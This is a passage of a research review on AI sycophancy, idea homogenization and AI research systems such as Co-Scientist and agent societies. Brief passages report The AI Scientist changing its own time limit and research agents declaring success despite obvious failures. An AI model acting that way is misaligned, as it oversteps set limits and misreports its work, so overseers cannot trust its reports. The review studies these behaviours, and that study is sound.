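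A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used relatively little reasoning. More time could have changed some labels. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know of relevant earlier work.

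More reading would probably not resolve other disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. These are close to disagreements about framing. The team kept only confident judgments with large gaps, which made the labels more reliable but probably removed many of the pairs where such disagreements mattered most. A model that scored 77% would have learned what these researchers broadly agree on. It could still share their blind spots, and a model that avoided one of them would score lower for it. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from the labels who was right.

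### Judging methods and judging questions

Models do better when their choices can be tested against results. *TasteVal* (2026) measured their research taste on eight tasks, scoring their choices of experiment by the outcome. The best model beat the expert baseline, but the task designers had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. They compared the newest models' research ideas with a leading scholar's published work. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If models have the same strengths when they judge research, they will be good at finding a weak control group or an unsuitable statistical test, but much less help in deciding whether the study was worth doing. One distinguished scholar's published papers are a demanding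 standard, though, and many people who direct AI assistants would also fail to choose better questions.

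## Studies of people who use models, and of what they publish

People can ignore an assistant's advice or correct for its bias, so a sycophantic answer doesn't always lead to a biased decision. Researchers have studied the effects by running experiments on people who take advice from models and by looking for changes in what scientists publish. Few of the experiments involve research, and most of the publication records date from before language models.

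### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

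People who talked to the approving version rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The gap in how right they felt was larger there, at 1.5 and 2.0 points. Whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

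The approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. A research assistant could similarly leave out a rival explanation for a result. Participants often called the approving models "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed the omission. They also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use those models again.

The experiments compared an approving model with a disapproving one and had no group that decided without AI. Some of the one-point gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that a model's stance can change how sure people are, but not whether an ordinary assistant makes them surer than they would have been alone.

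### Thirty decisions with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After reading about a decision, they said which way they leaned. They then decided alone, or after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In a third condition, the chatbot also had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

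The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up, in standard deviations of the choices that people made alone.

| Condition | Chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Final gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it brought the two groups about a fifth closer together. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only task with even marginal evidence of a wider gap was about how much people would pay for coffee. Of 249 researchers in the field who predicted the result, 82% expected the advice to push the groups apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without AI. Sycophancy therefore did influence decisions, but it took an unusually large amount to cancel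 the benefit of the advice.

Slanted advice can bring people's views closer together. Suppose a believer thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely and a sceptic thinks 30%. The assistant's estimate is 50%, but it shifts its answer 10 points towards each user's view, telling the believer 60% and the sceptic 40%. If both move halfway towards what they hear, they end up at 65% and 35%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 because even the slanted answers were less extreme than the users' own views.

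Users who expect the slant can subtract it. If w is the weight they give to the advice, then

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + 2w × (slant − expected slant).

The table applies this to the believer and the sceptic, with w = 0.5.

| Slant towards the user | Slant the user expects | Gap after advice (40 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 50 |

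Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model of this kind, in which people are used to some sycophancy and correct for it. Extra sycophancy then weakens the effect of the advice, as in the fourth row. Their other findings fit this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, perhaps because they knew what to expect. The gap also shrank more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing points, though these are only correlations. Longer chats did not bring people closer together, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

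The explanation only works if the assistant has information that the user lacks. In the rule-discovery experiment with 557 people, the default model mainly contributed the next number sequence, and those sequences apparently did little to contradict participants' guesses. An assistant working on an open research question may also have little independent information and may base its estimate largely on how the user described the problem.

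Several of the 30 tasks resemble steps in research. Participants updated a probability after seeing new evidence, combined reports from two people who had seen different amounts of data, decided what to pay for a signal that was right 60% of the time, and chose when to stop searching for a better option. On the tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. But every task came with a fixed question and answer scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would question a framing, though it is good evidence about how they weigh evidence within one.

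The participants had also formed their leanings only minutes earlier. A scientist who has defended a theory for ten years has more to lose by changing position, and may be more like Cheng's participants, who were judging their own behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them gave more supporting than opposing points, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no clear trend since 2024.

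The two studies seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. Cheng's participants preferred approval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. But Cheng's study compared approval with outright disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's compared strong agreement with moderate agreement. People may like moderate agreement best.

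### Better individual work, more similar collections

Advice that makes people's answers more alike is usually good when a question has one correct answer, but when there are many good answers, people may all end up with the same one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between the two kinds of task, so the advice probably also made people's answers more alike on matters of taste.

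Early experiments on creative work found this pattern. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

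People who use a model to come up with ideas may not notice that other users' ideas are similar to theirs. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people come up with ideas using either ChatGPT or a deck of cards with prompts for creative thinking. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. A scientist who reads twenty suggestions from an assistant may likewise find them varied, without knowing that colleagues elsewhere have received much the same list.

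*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyses data from earlier brainstorming experiments. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT gave their toys the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of one another.

Such a trade is worthwhile only if enough ideas remain distinct. Suppose ten researchers working alone each have a 5% chance of a breakthrough idea. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If an assistant doubles each researcher's chance to 10% but leads all ten to the same idea, the group's chance falls to 10%. The group needs at least five distinct ideas to do as well as before, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 41%. Each researcher has a reason to use the assistant whether or not the group benefits, because it doubles their own chance.

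The loss of variety depends partly on whether the person or the model leads the exchange. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to find new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas. One group worked without AI, and a second used an ordinary chatbot. In a third group, the model rewrote each participant's idea. In the fourth, the model asked questions about the idea, and in the fifth it offered suggestions, but participants in both groups did the rewriting themselves. Experts from the car industry rated the results.

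The ideas that the model rewrote were much better but less diverse, and participants felt less ownership of them. Suggestions also improved quality without reducing diversity, and questions increased both. A second experiment, in which 640 people thought up products, confirmed the main findings.

The model rewrote ideas that participants already had, so homogenization can occur even when a person supplies the starting point. Some of it may only be in the wording, because Maier and colleagues measured diversity with text embeddings, and Deng and colleagues found that such measures exaggerate how similar model-written texts are. This exaggeration is a weaker explanation for the gain in diversity from questions, because people wrote those versions themselves.

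Car sensors and toys are far from research, where people know the subject and may have strong opinions about it. In human–AI experiments closer to research, the style of collaboration may matter less for quality. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals that researchers had developed under two styles of collaboration. Experts gave them similar overall ratings, though each style was rated higher on some individual qualities. The two sets of proposals could still differ greatly in diversity, just as Doshi and Hauser's stories improved while becoming more alike.

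### What scientists ask for

Scientists bring their own research ideas to a model in some exchanges and ask it for ideas in others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When exploring directions for research, scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

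According to a Chinese press summary, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), about 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages about research ideas. In 35% of such messages they brought a specific question for ChatGPT to help with, in 36% they asked it to improve an existing idea, and in 23% they asked it to come up with research questions. The other 6% fitted none of these groups.

Scientists therefore supplied the question or the idea in about 71% of these messages. In those cases they have already set the framing, and the main risk is that ChatGPT develops it without challenging it. When scientists ask what to study, the greater risk is that their research becomes more alike, because thousands of them may receive similar suggestions. These requests may matter more than their share of messages suggests, since one request can determine the subject of hundreds of later messages.

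Scientists asked the AI for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests on average, and more often when a request called for greater expertise. They may have checked other answers elsewhere or ignored them, so the lack of a follow-up doesn't show that they accepted an answer uncritically.

An automated tool sorted the messages into categories without OpenAI's researchers reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but prevented anyone from checking the labels by hand. The tool could distinguish a request to refine an idea from a request for a new one, but the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT's replies agreed with the scientists. It is also unknown how many of ChatGPT's ideas ended up in papers, which Liao himself calls an important open question (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). The participants had also signed up for an AI plan, so they were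 probably keener on AI than most scientists.

### Narrower topics in published papers

If models send many scientists in the same directions, published research should become narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, is the largest study of this question. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from the title and abstract whether a paper used AI. The model identified 310,957 papers that did, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with human experts' labels (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect).

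To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding, drew repeated samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and calculated the diameter of the region each sample covered. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. The AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics.

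Most of this evidence is about older kinds of AI. The study divides its period into conventional machine learning (1980–2014), deep learning (2015–2022) and generative AI (from 2023, just after ChatGPT's release). The data therefore cover 43 years before the generative era and a little over two years of it. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images. Neither proposes research questions or agrees with its user. Results from the generative era point in the same direction, but the researchers call them preliminary.

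Even in those last two years, the study mostly misses the use of AI as a research assistant. A biologist who trains a neural network to classify cells will usually say so in the abstract, but one who asks ChatGPT which experiment to run next probably won't, so the study would count that paper as one without AI.

The researchers explain the narrowing mainly by the availability of data, rather than by agreement or typical answers. They found that scientists adopted AI disproportionately in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to adoption. Machine learning needs data, so scientists who want to use it have a reason to choose questions on which data already exist. A tool can therefore change which questions people ask even if its output contains no opinion about them.

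Part of the measured difference may also come from shared vocabulary. Abstracts of AI papers use many of the same terms, such as "neural network", which could bring their embeddings closer together even when their subjects are as different as rocks and tumours.

Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues think this shows scientists crowding around popular topics without engaging with each other's work. But papers citing an AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics. An AI method may attract users from unrelated areas who have little reason to cite one another, so the lower citation rate doesn't necessarily mean that a field has become narrower.

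### Why publication records do not show cause

AI papers can cover fewer topics than other papers even if AI changed nobody's choice of topic. For example, a field might have ten equally popular topics, three of which have large datasets. If everyone keeps their topic and only the scientists with large datasets start using AI, the AI papers will cover three topics and the other papers will cover seven, but the field as a whole will still cover all ten.

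According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and found that scientists use the model most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest. If so, papers written with its help would differ from other papers even before the model had any effect on them.

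The same difficulty affects findings in favour of AI, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this matching cannot remove every such difference. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) found that adopters of language models produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint site.

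*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more highly cited. This is compatible with the finding of narrower topics, because papers can each be novel and still together cover a narrow range of topics. That would resemble the creativity experiments, in which individual work improved while the collection became more uniform. Neither finding about papers establishes that AI was the cause.

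Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study of AI use in grant proposals, in which the pattern of funding and later papers differed between two US agencies, the NIH and the NSF. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical research, so it is not simply due to the subjects the agencies fund. The same model biases could therefore have different effects on what gets published, depending on who funds the work.

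Following a whole field over time avoids the problem of comparing adopters with other scientists, but any trend could also have been caused by something else that changed in the same years. This applies to the trends that Bao and colleagues found in 39 million papers.

Random assignment would deal with both problems. 智东西 reports that OpenAI planned to give free access to its research plan to the first 50,000 eligible applicants in November 2026, and to two collaborators of each. If it had instead held a lottery among more applicants, researchers could have compared the later papers of winners and losers. Some losers would have paid for access or used another model, which would have made any effect look smaller, but the two groups would have started out alike.

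Such a lottery could show whether access to an assistant narrows the range of topics a field studies. To show whether the assistant amplifies scientists' own framings, the organisers would also need to ask applicants beforehand which questions they thought worth studying and what results they expected. They could then test whether the winners' papers followed those answers more closely than the losers' papers did.

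## Whether AI research systems find their own hypotheses

A scientist who asks ChatGPT to refine an idea supplies the idea, but several laboratories now run systems that need only a goal. These systems propose and rank hypotheses before the scientist reads any of them. If a system suggests a good explanation that the scientist had missed or ruled out, it has challenged at least part of the scientist's view. Whether it did so depends on what the scientist gave it at the start.

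### How Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist is a set of agents that run on the company's Gemini language models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the scientist can intervene at every step.

| Step | What the agents do | What the scientist can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Turn the request into a plan with constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses | The question, background papers, limits on acceptable answers |
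| Generation | Search the literature, stage debates between simulated experts, look for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true | A restricted set of papers to build on |
| Criticism | Check each hypothesis for errors and novelty, then break it into assumptions and check those | Reviews |
| Ranking | Compare hypotheses in pairs, often through simulated debates | Hypotheses of their own, which enter the same tournament |
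| Revision | Combine, simplify or depart from the leading hypotheses, and enter the new versions in the tournament | A revised goal |
| Overview | Summarize the leading hypotheses and suggest experiments | The final choice of what to test |

The ranking uses the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, then gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. In the standard version, hypothesis A should beat hypothesis B with probability

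1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis that is 200 points ahead should therefore win 76% of the time. A language model judges each comparison, so a high rating means that the model prefers the hypothesis to its rivals. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. Experts were harder to convince. On 11 biomedical problems, they ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5.

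The scientist's framing has most influence at the start. By default, every hypothesis must fit the scientist's goal, preferences and constraints precisely. This puts a hypothesis that implies the goal is misconceived at a disadvantage, as a proposal that rejects its question would be with the judges in *TASTE*. The agents question the assumptions behind each hypothesis, but only the scientist revises the goal. In a study of liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), people chose to look for epigenetic targets, which are molecules that control how genes are switched on and off, and the system found specific ones. Experts picked three of the leading hypotheses, and drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

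Another agent collects the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and adds a summary of them to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug for a nerve disease that may not be able to pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews identify the problem, the summary ensures that all later reviews do. The summary could spread a mistaken objection just as widely, which could make the surviving hypotheses more alike. The developers warn that such systems could homogenize research directions.

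### The gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a cell. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which build their own heads but need tails from phages. A given tail usually works on only a few kinds of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs are found in many species. After years of work, the team found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many phages, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria.

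Before publishing their finding, the team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that after two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the finding. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, the system had received only Costa's research question, introduction and list of references.

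Those references contained much of the answer. The system received the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails, according to the New Scientist report *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*. When the paper came out, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside cells. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

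The system's main contribution was therefore to propose a wide range of tails without the limit the researchers had assumed. It may have recognised that the limit was unjustified, or it may have overlooked it, as New Scientist suggests. Co-Scientist's instructions require each hypothesis to state and justify any conflict with earlier literature, so a deliberate rejection of the limit should have appeared in the output. The distinction matters for later use because a system that overlooks limits will occasionally get past a false one but will also ignore many real ones.

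Press coverage, such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, contrasted the system's two days with the team's ten years, which included identifying the puzzle and running the experiments. Co-Scientist was given the puzzle and ran no experiments. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team chose a question they had already explored. This made for a good test, because the answer was known but not public, but it also meant the team already knew the question was worth asking.

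The two sides draw different conclusions from the match. Penadés and his co-authors think AI can be a "creative engine" for science. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the study "more of a showcase paper". A sceptic in the online discussion *Sparks of original thought* argues that the system merely synthesized what it had been given. The sceptic is probably right about the top hypothesis, though scientists also make discoveries by combining published results. Having the references was apparently not enough, since other AI systems the team tried did not find the answer.

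The lower-ranked hypotheses are better evidence that the system can go beyond its director's view. Penadés said that all four made sense, and that one was an idea the team had never thought of and had started working on. He could hardly have hinted at an idea he had never had. But this is still a scientist's opinion of an untested idea, and such opinions often change once the idea is tested.

### Systems that do more of the work

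Other systems divide the work differently. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* reports that Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, can propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which researchers set the objective, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and an automated laboratory ran them. The test protein glows green, which gives a fast and unambiguous signal, so GPT-5 could search for better designs without having to set its own measure of success.

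The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, has more freedom. It proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, writes a paper and reviews it. One of its ideas was about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a human researcher independently published effectively the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution. This suggests that the system can find questions worth pursuing, although grokking was one of a few topics for which its developers had supplied working code as a starting point.

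Anthropic has made a stronger claim for its biology laboratory, where Claude agents read and propose hypotheses and human scientists run the experiments. In September 2026 it announced that 950 agents had found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme in 21 hours. Some biologists replied that finding an odd pattern is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this. Such disputes will be hard to settle while scientists discuss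 unpublished work with the same models that developers use to look for discoveries.

A controlled comparison gave less encouraging results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers on open problems in AI. The agents had six days and a computing budget but no scientific help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the agents completed substantial engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the human authors then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and gave them a 2 and a 1. These reviewers had written rival papers and may have preferred their own approach. But they also objected to the logic of one agent, which had tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signals existed.

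### The society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) followed a much larger group of agents for twelve weeks. Andreas Maier describes the project in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). People at 35 laboratories chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The studies were mostly about small language models.

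The agents did not simply confirm their own hypotheses. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that the main hypothesis was supported, and 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected a claim they had made before their study came out. But the agents were often too quick to reject a hypothesis. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A director should therefore be as careful with an agent's rejection of a hypothesis as with its support for one.

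Criticism was most useful when an agent could run the code. Reviewers who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion.

Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research, but this may not be true of a typical laboratory in the study. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory,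 which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The novelty scores are also doubtful because both raters read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the study failed a simple check using scrambled words.

A second comparison gives stronger evidence of a gap in novelty. It covered continual learning, the study of how models can keep learning without forgetting what they already know.

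| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. But the selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole gap in how often humans and agents introduced something new. If only 20% of human researchers' manuscripts did so, conferences would have to be 36 times as likely to accept those manuscripts as the rest. The agents instead tended to diagnose a problem in a test environment they had built themselves, without offering a solution. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them converge on an early leader, as Zollman's model of scientific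 communities would predict.

### Disproofs of famous conjectures

The strongest evidence that AI can challenge human beliefs comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI disproved three conjectures that had shaped research for decades.

The first is Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for every positive ε once n is large enough. A disproof has to show that, for some fixed positive ε, the number is at least n^(1+ε) for arbitrarily large n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a disproof in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

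The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first. A counterexample is a function with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output. Anthropic's model Fable helped find one in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

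The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, where "short" means bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. OpenAI released an AI disproof in November, and it passed the proof checker Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones. The AI share might be much lower if AI systems strongly deferred to mathematicians' expectations. The comparison is rough, though, because AI and people may have solved different kinds of problem.

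All three disproofs contradicted the expected answer, but people had posed the question, defined its terms and agreed that a proof would settle it. Someone must still check that the computer has proved the intended statement. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a difference between the theorem in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version that Lean had checked. A verified certificate can also settle a question without showing people what they had misunderstood. Torres reports that mathematicians are organising to extract a readable proof from one that nobody yet understands.

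Biology has no comparable check. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biological test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A biologist whose AI system rejects a favoured hypothesis can doubt the result for much longer than a mathematician who has seen a counterexample.

### A scale of independence

These cases differ in how much the system decided for itself. The scale below runs from the least independence to the most.

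| Level | What the system decides | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The answer to a question that people have defined | The three disproofs; GPT-5's protein experiments |
| Choosing a hypothesis | Which explanation or approach to propose for a given problem | Co-Scientist; Robin; the two trials on open problems in AI |
| Choosing a question | What to investigate within a topic that people have set | The AI Scientist; the 936 agents; Anthropic's biology agents, if they noticed the pattern unprompted |
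| Rejecting a framing | That the director's question, concepts, assumptions or measure of success should change | No clear case |

The levels measure independence, not difficulty. Disproving the Jacobian conjecture was far harder than choosing a topic for a small experiment, even though it ranks lower. Work at the higher levels is also harder to check. A proof can settle an answer, and an experiment can support a hypothesis, but whether a question was worth asking is usually a matter of opinion. Systems may therefore look worse at the higher levels partly because good work there is harder to recognise, although the agents' bad reviews and the gap in continual learning suggest they are also less capable there.

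Two cases come close to the top level. Co-Scientist dropped the assumed limit on where tails come from, but perhaps without noticing it. In the society of agents, an editor warned that several studies had misleading tests. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into its benchmark, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent rejected a measure of success for a good reason, but the measure was in its own study and the warning had come from the editor.

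An AI research system can ignore an instruction without rejecting its director's framing. For example, *AI Finds A Way* describes The AI Scientist changing its own time limit. A director learns something from a challenge only if the system gives a reason the director can examine.

An answer at the lowest level can still lead people to change their framing. Mathematicians who had built on the Jacobian conjecture must now ask which functions can be reversed and why the others can't. The system supplied a fact that didn't fit their framing, and people changed the framing. This division of labour could work in other fields, as long as people accept the facts the system supplies.

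### What success stories leave out

Except for djbinder's count and the two larger agent studies, these cases are known mainly because they succeeded. If a developer tests a system on 20 unpublished discoveries, and it has a 10% chance of ranking the right answer first on each, the chance of at least one success is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The gene-transfer match therefore shows that Co-Scientist can find such an answer, but not how often it does.

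*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports failures as well as a success. It describes six agents that were given four research ideas, of which three failed and one led to a published paper. Someone who read only that published paper would not have known about the failures. The agents also tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so a director who relied on their reports could have counted some of the failures as successes. djbinder's list is more informative about failures, because it ranks problems by how often papers mentioned them and not by whether AI had solved them. But it contains only questions that people had already asked, so it can't show whether AI asks good ones.

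A success story also doesn't show what the system would have proposed for a different director. To test whether Co-Scientist amplifies a framing, two groups of biologists who favour different explanations could each write the goal for the same puzzle. For cf-PICIs, one group might suspect that they spread using tails taken from phages, and the other that they pass directly between touching bacteria. The system would have followed the groups' framings if each group's leading hypotheses matched its own suspicion, but not if both groups received the same hypotheses.

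## Trials of ways to get dissent and variety from models

A director who can't recruit colleagues with opposing views can try to get opposition from the assistant. They can reword a request, ask for several answers, or assign the model a role, and a developer can change the training. These methods are useful if they produce correct objections or a wider range of approaches, not just more varied wording.

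More dissent is not always better. Suppose half of a director's hypotheses are wrong, and an assistant objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. An objection then raises the probability that a hypothesis is wrong only from 50% to 53%. If another assistant objects to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, it objects less than half as often, but each objection raises the probability to 86%.

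Most trials measured how often models agreed with users, or how much the models' answers varied. The tasks were mainly personal advice, debate questions, stories and product design. Few trials tested whether an objection was correct, and few involved research.

### Changing the request

The simplest remedy is to ask a question instead of stating a claim. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that affirmed or denied the claim with varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and other signs of sycophancy.

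Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to plain statements scored higher, and scores rose further when the statement included "I believe" and were highest with "I am convinced". Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from how sycophancy was measured, because a question contains no opinion for the reply to agree with.

The researchers then tested remedies on the statements. The table shows estimated sycophancy on their statistical scale, where lower is better.

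| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Tell the model to restate the claim as a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Have a separate model restate the claim, and pass on only the question | −0.55 |

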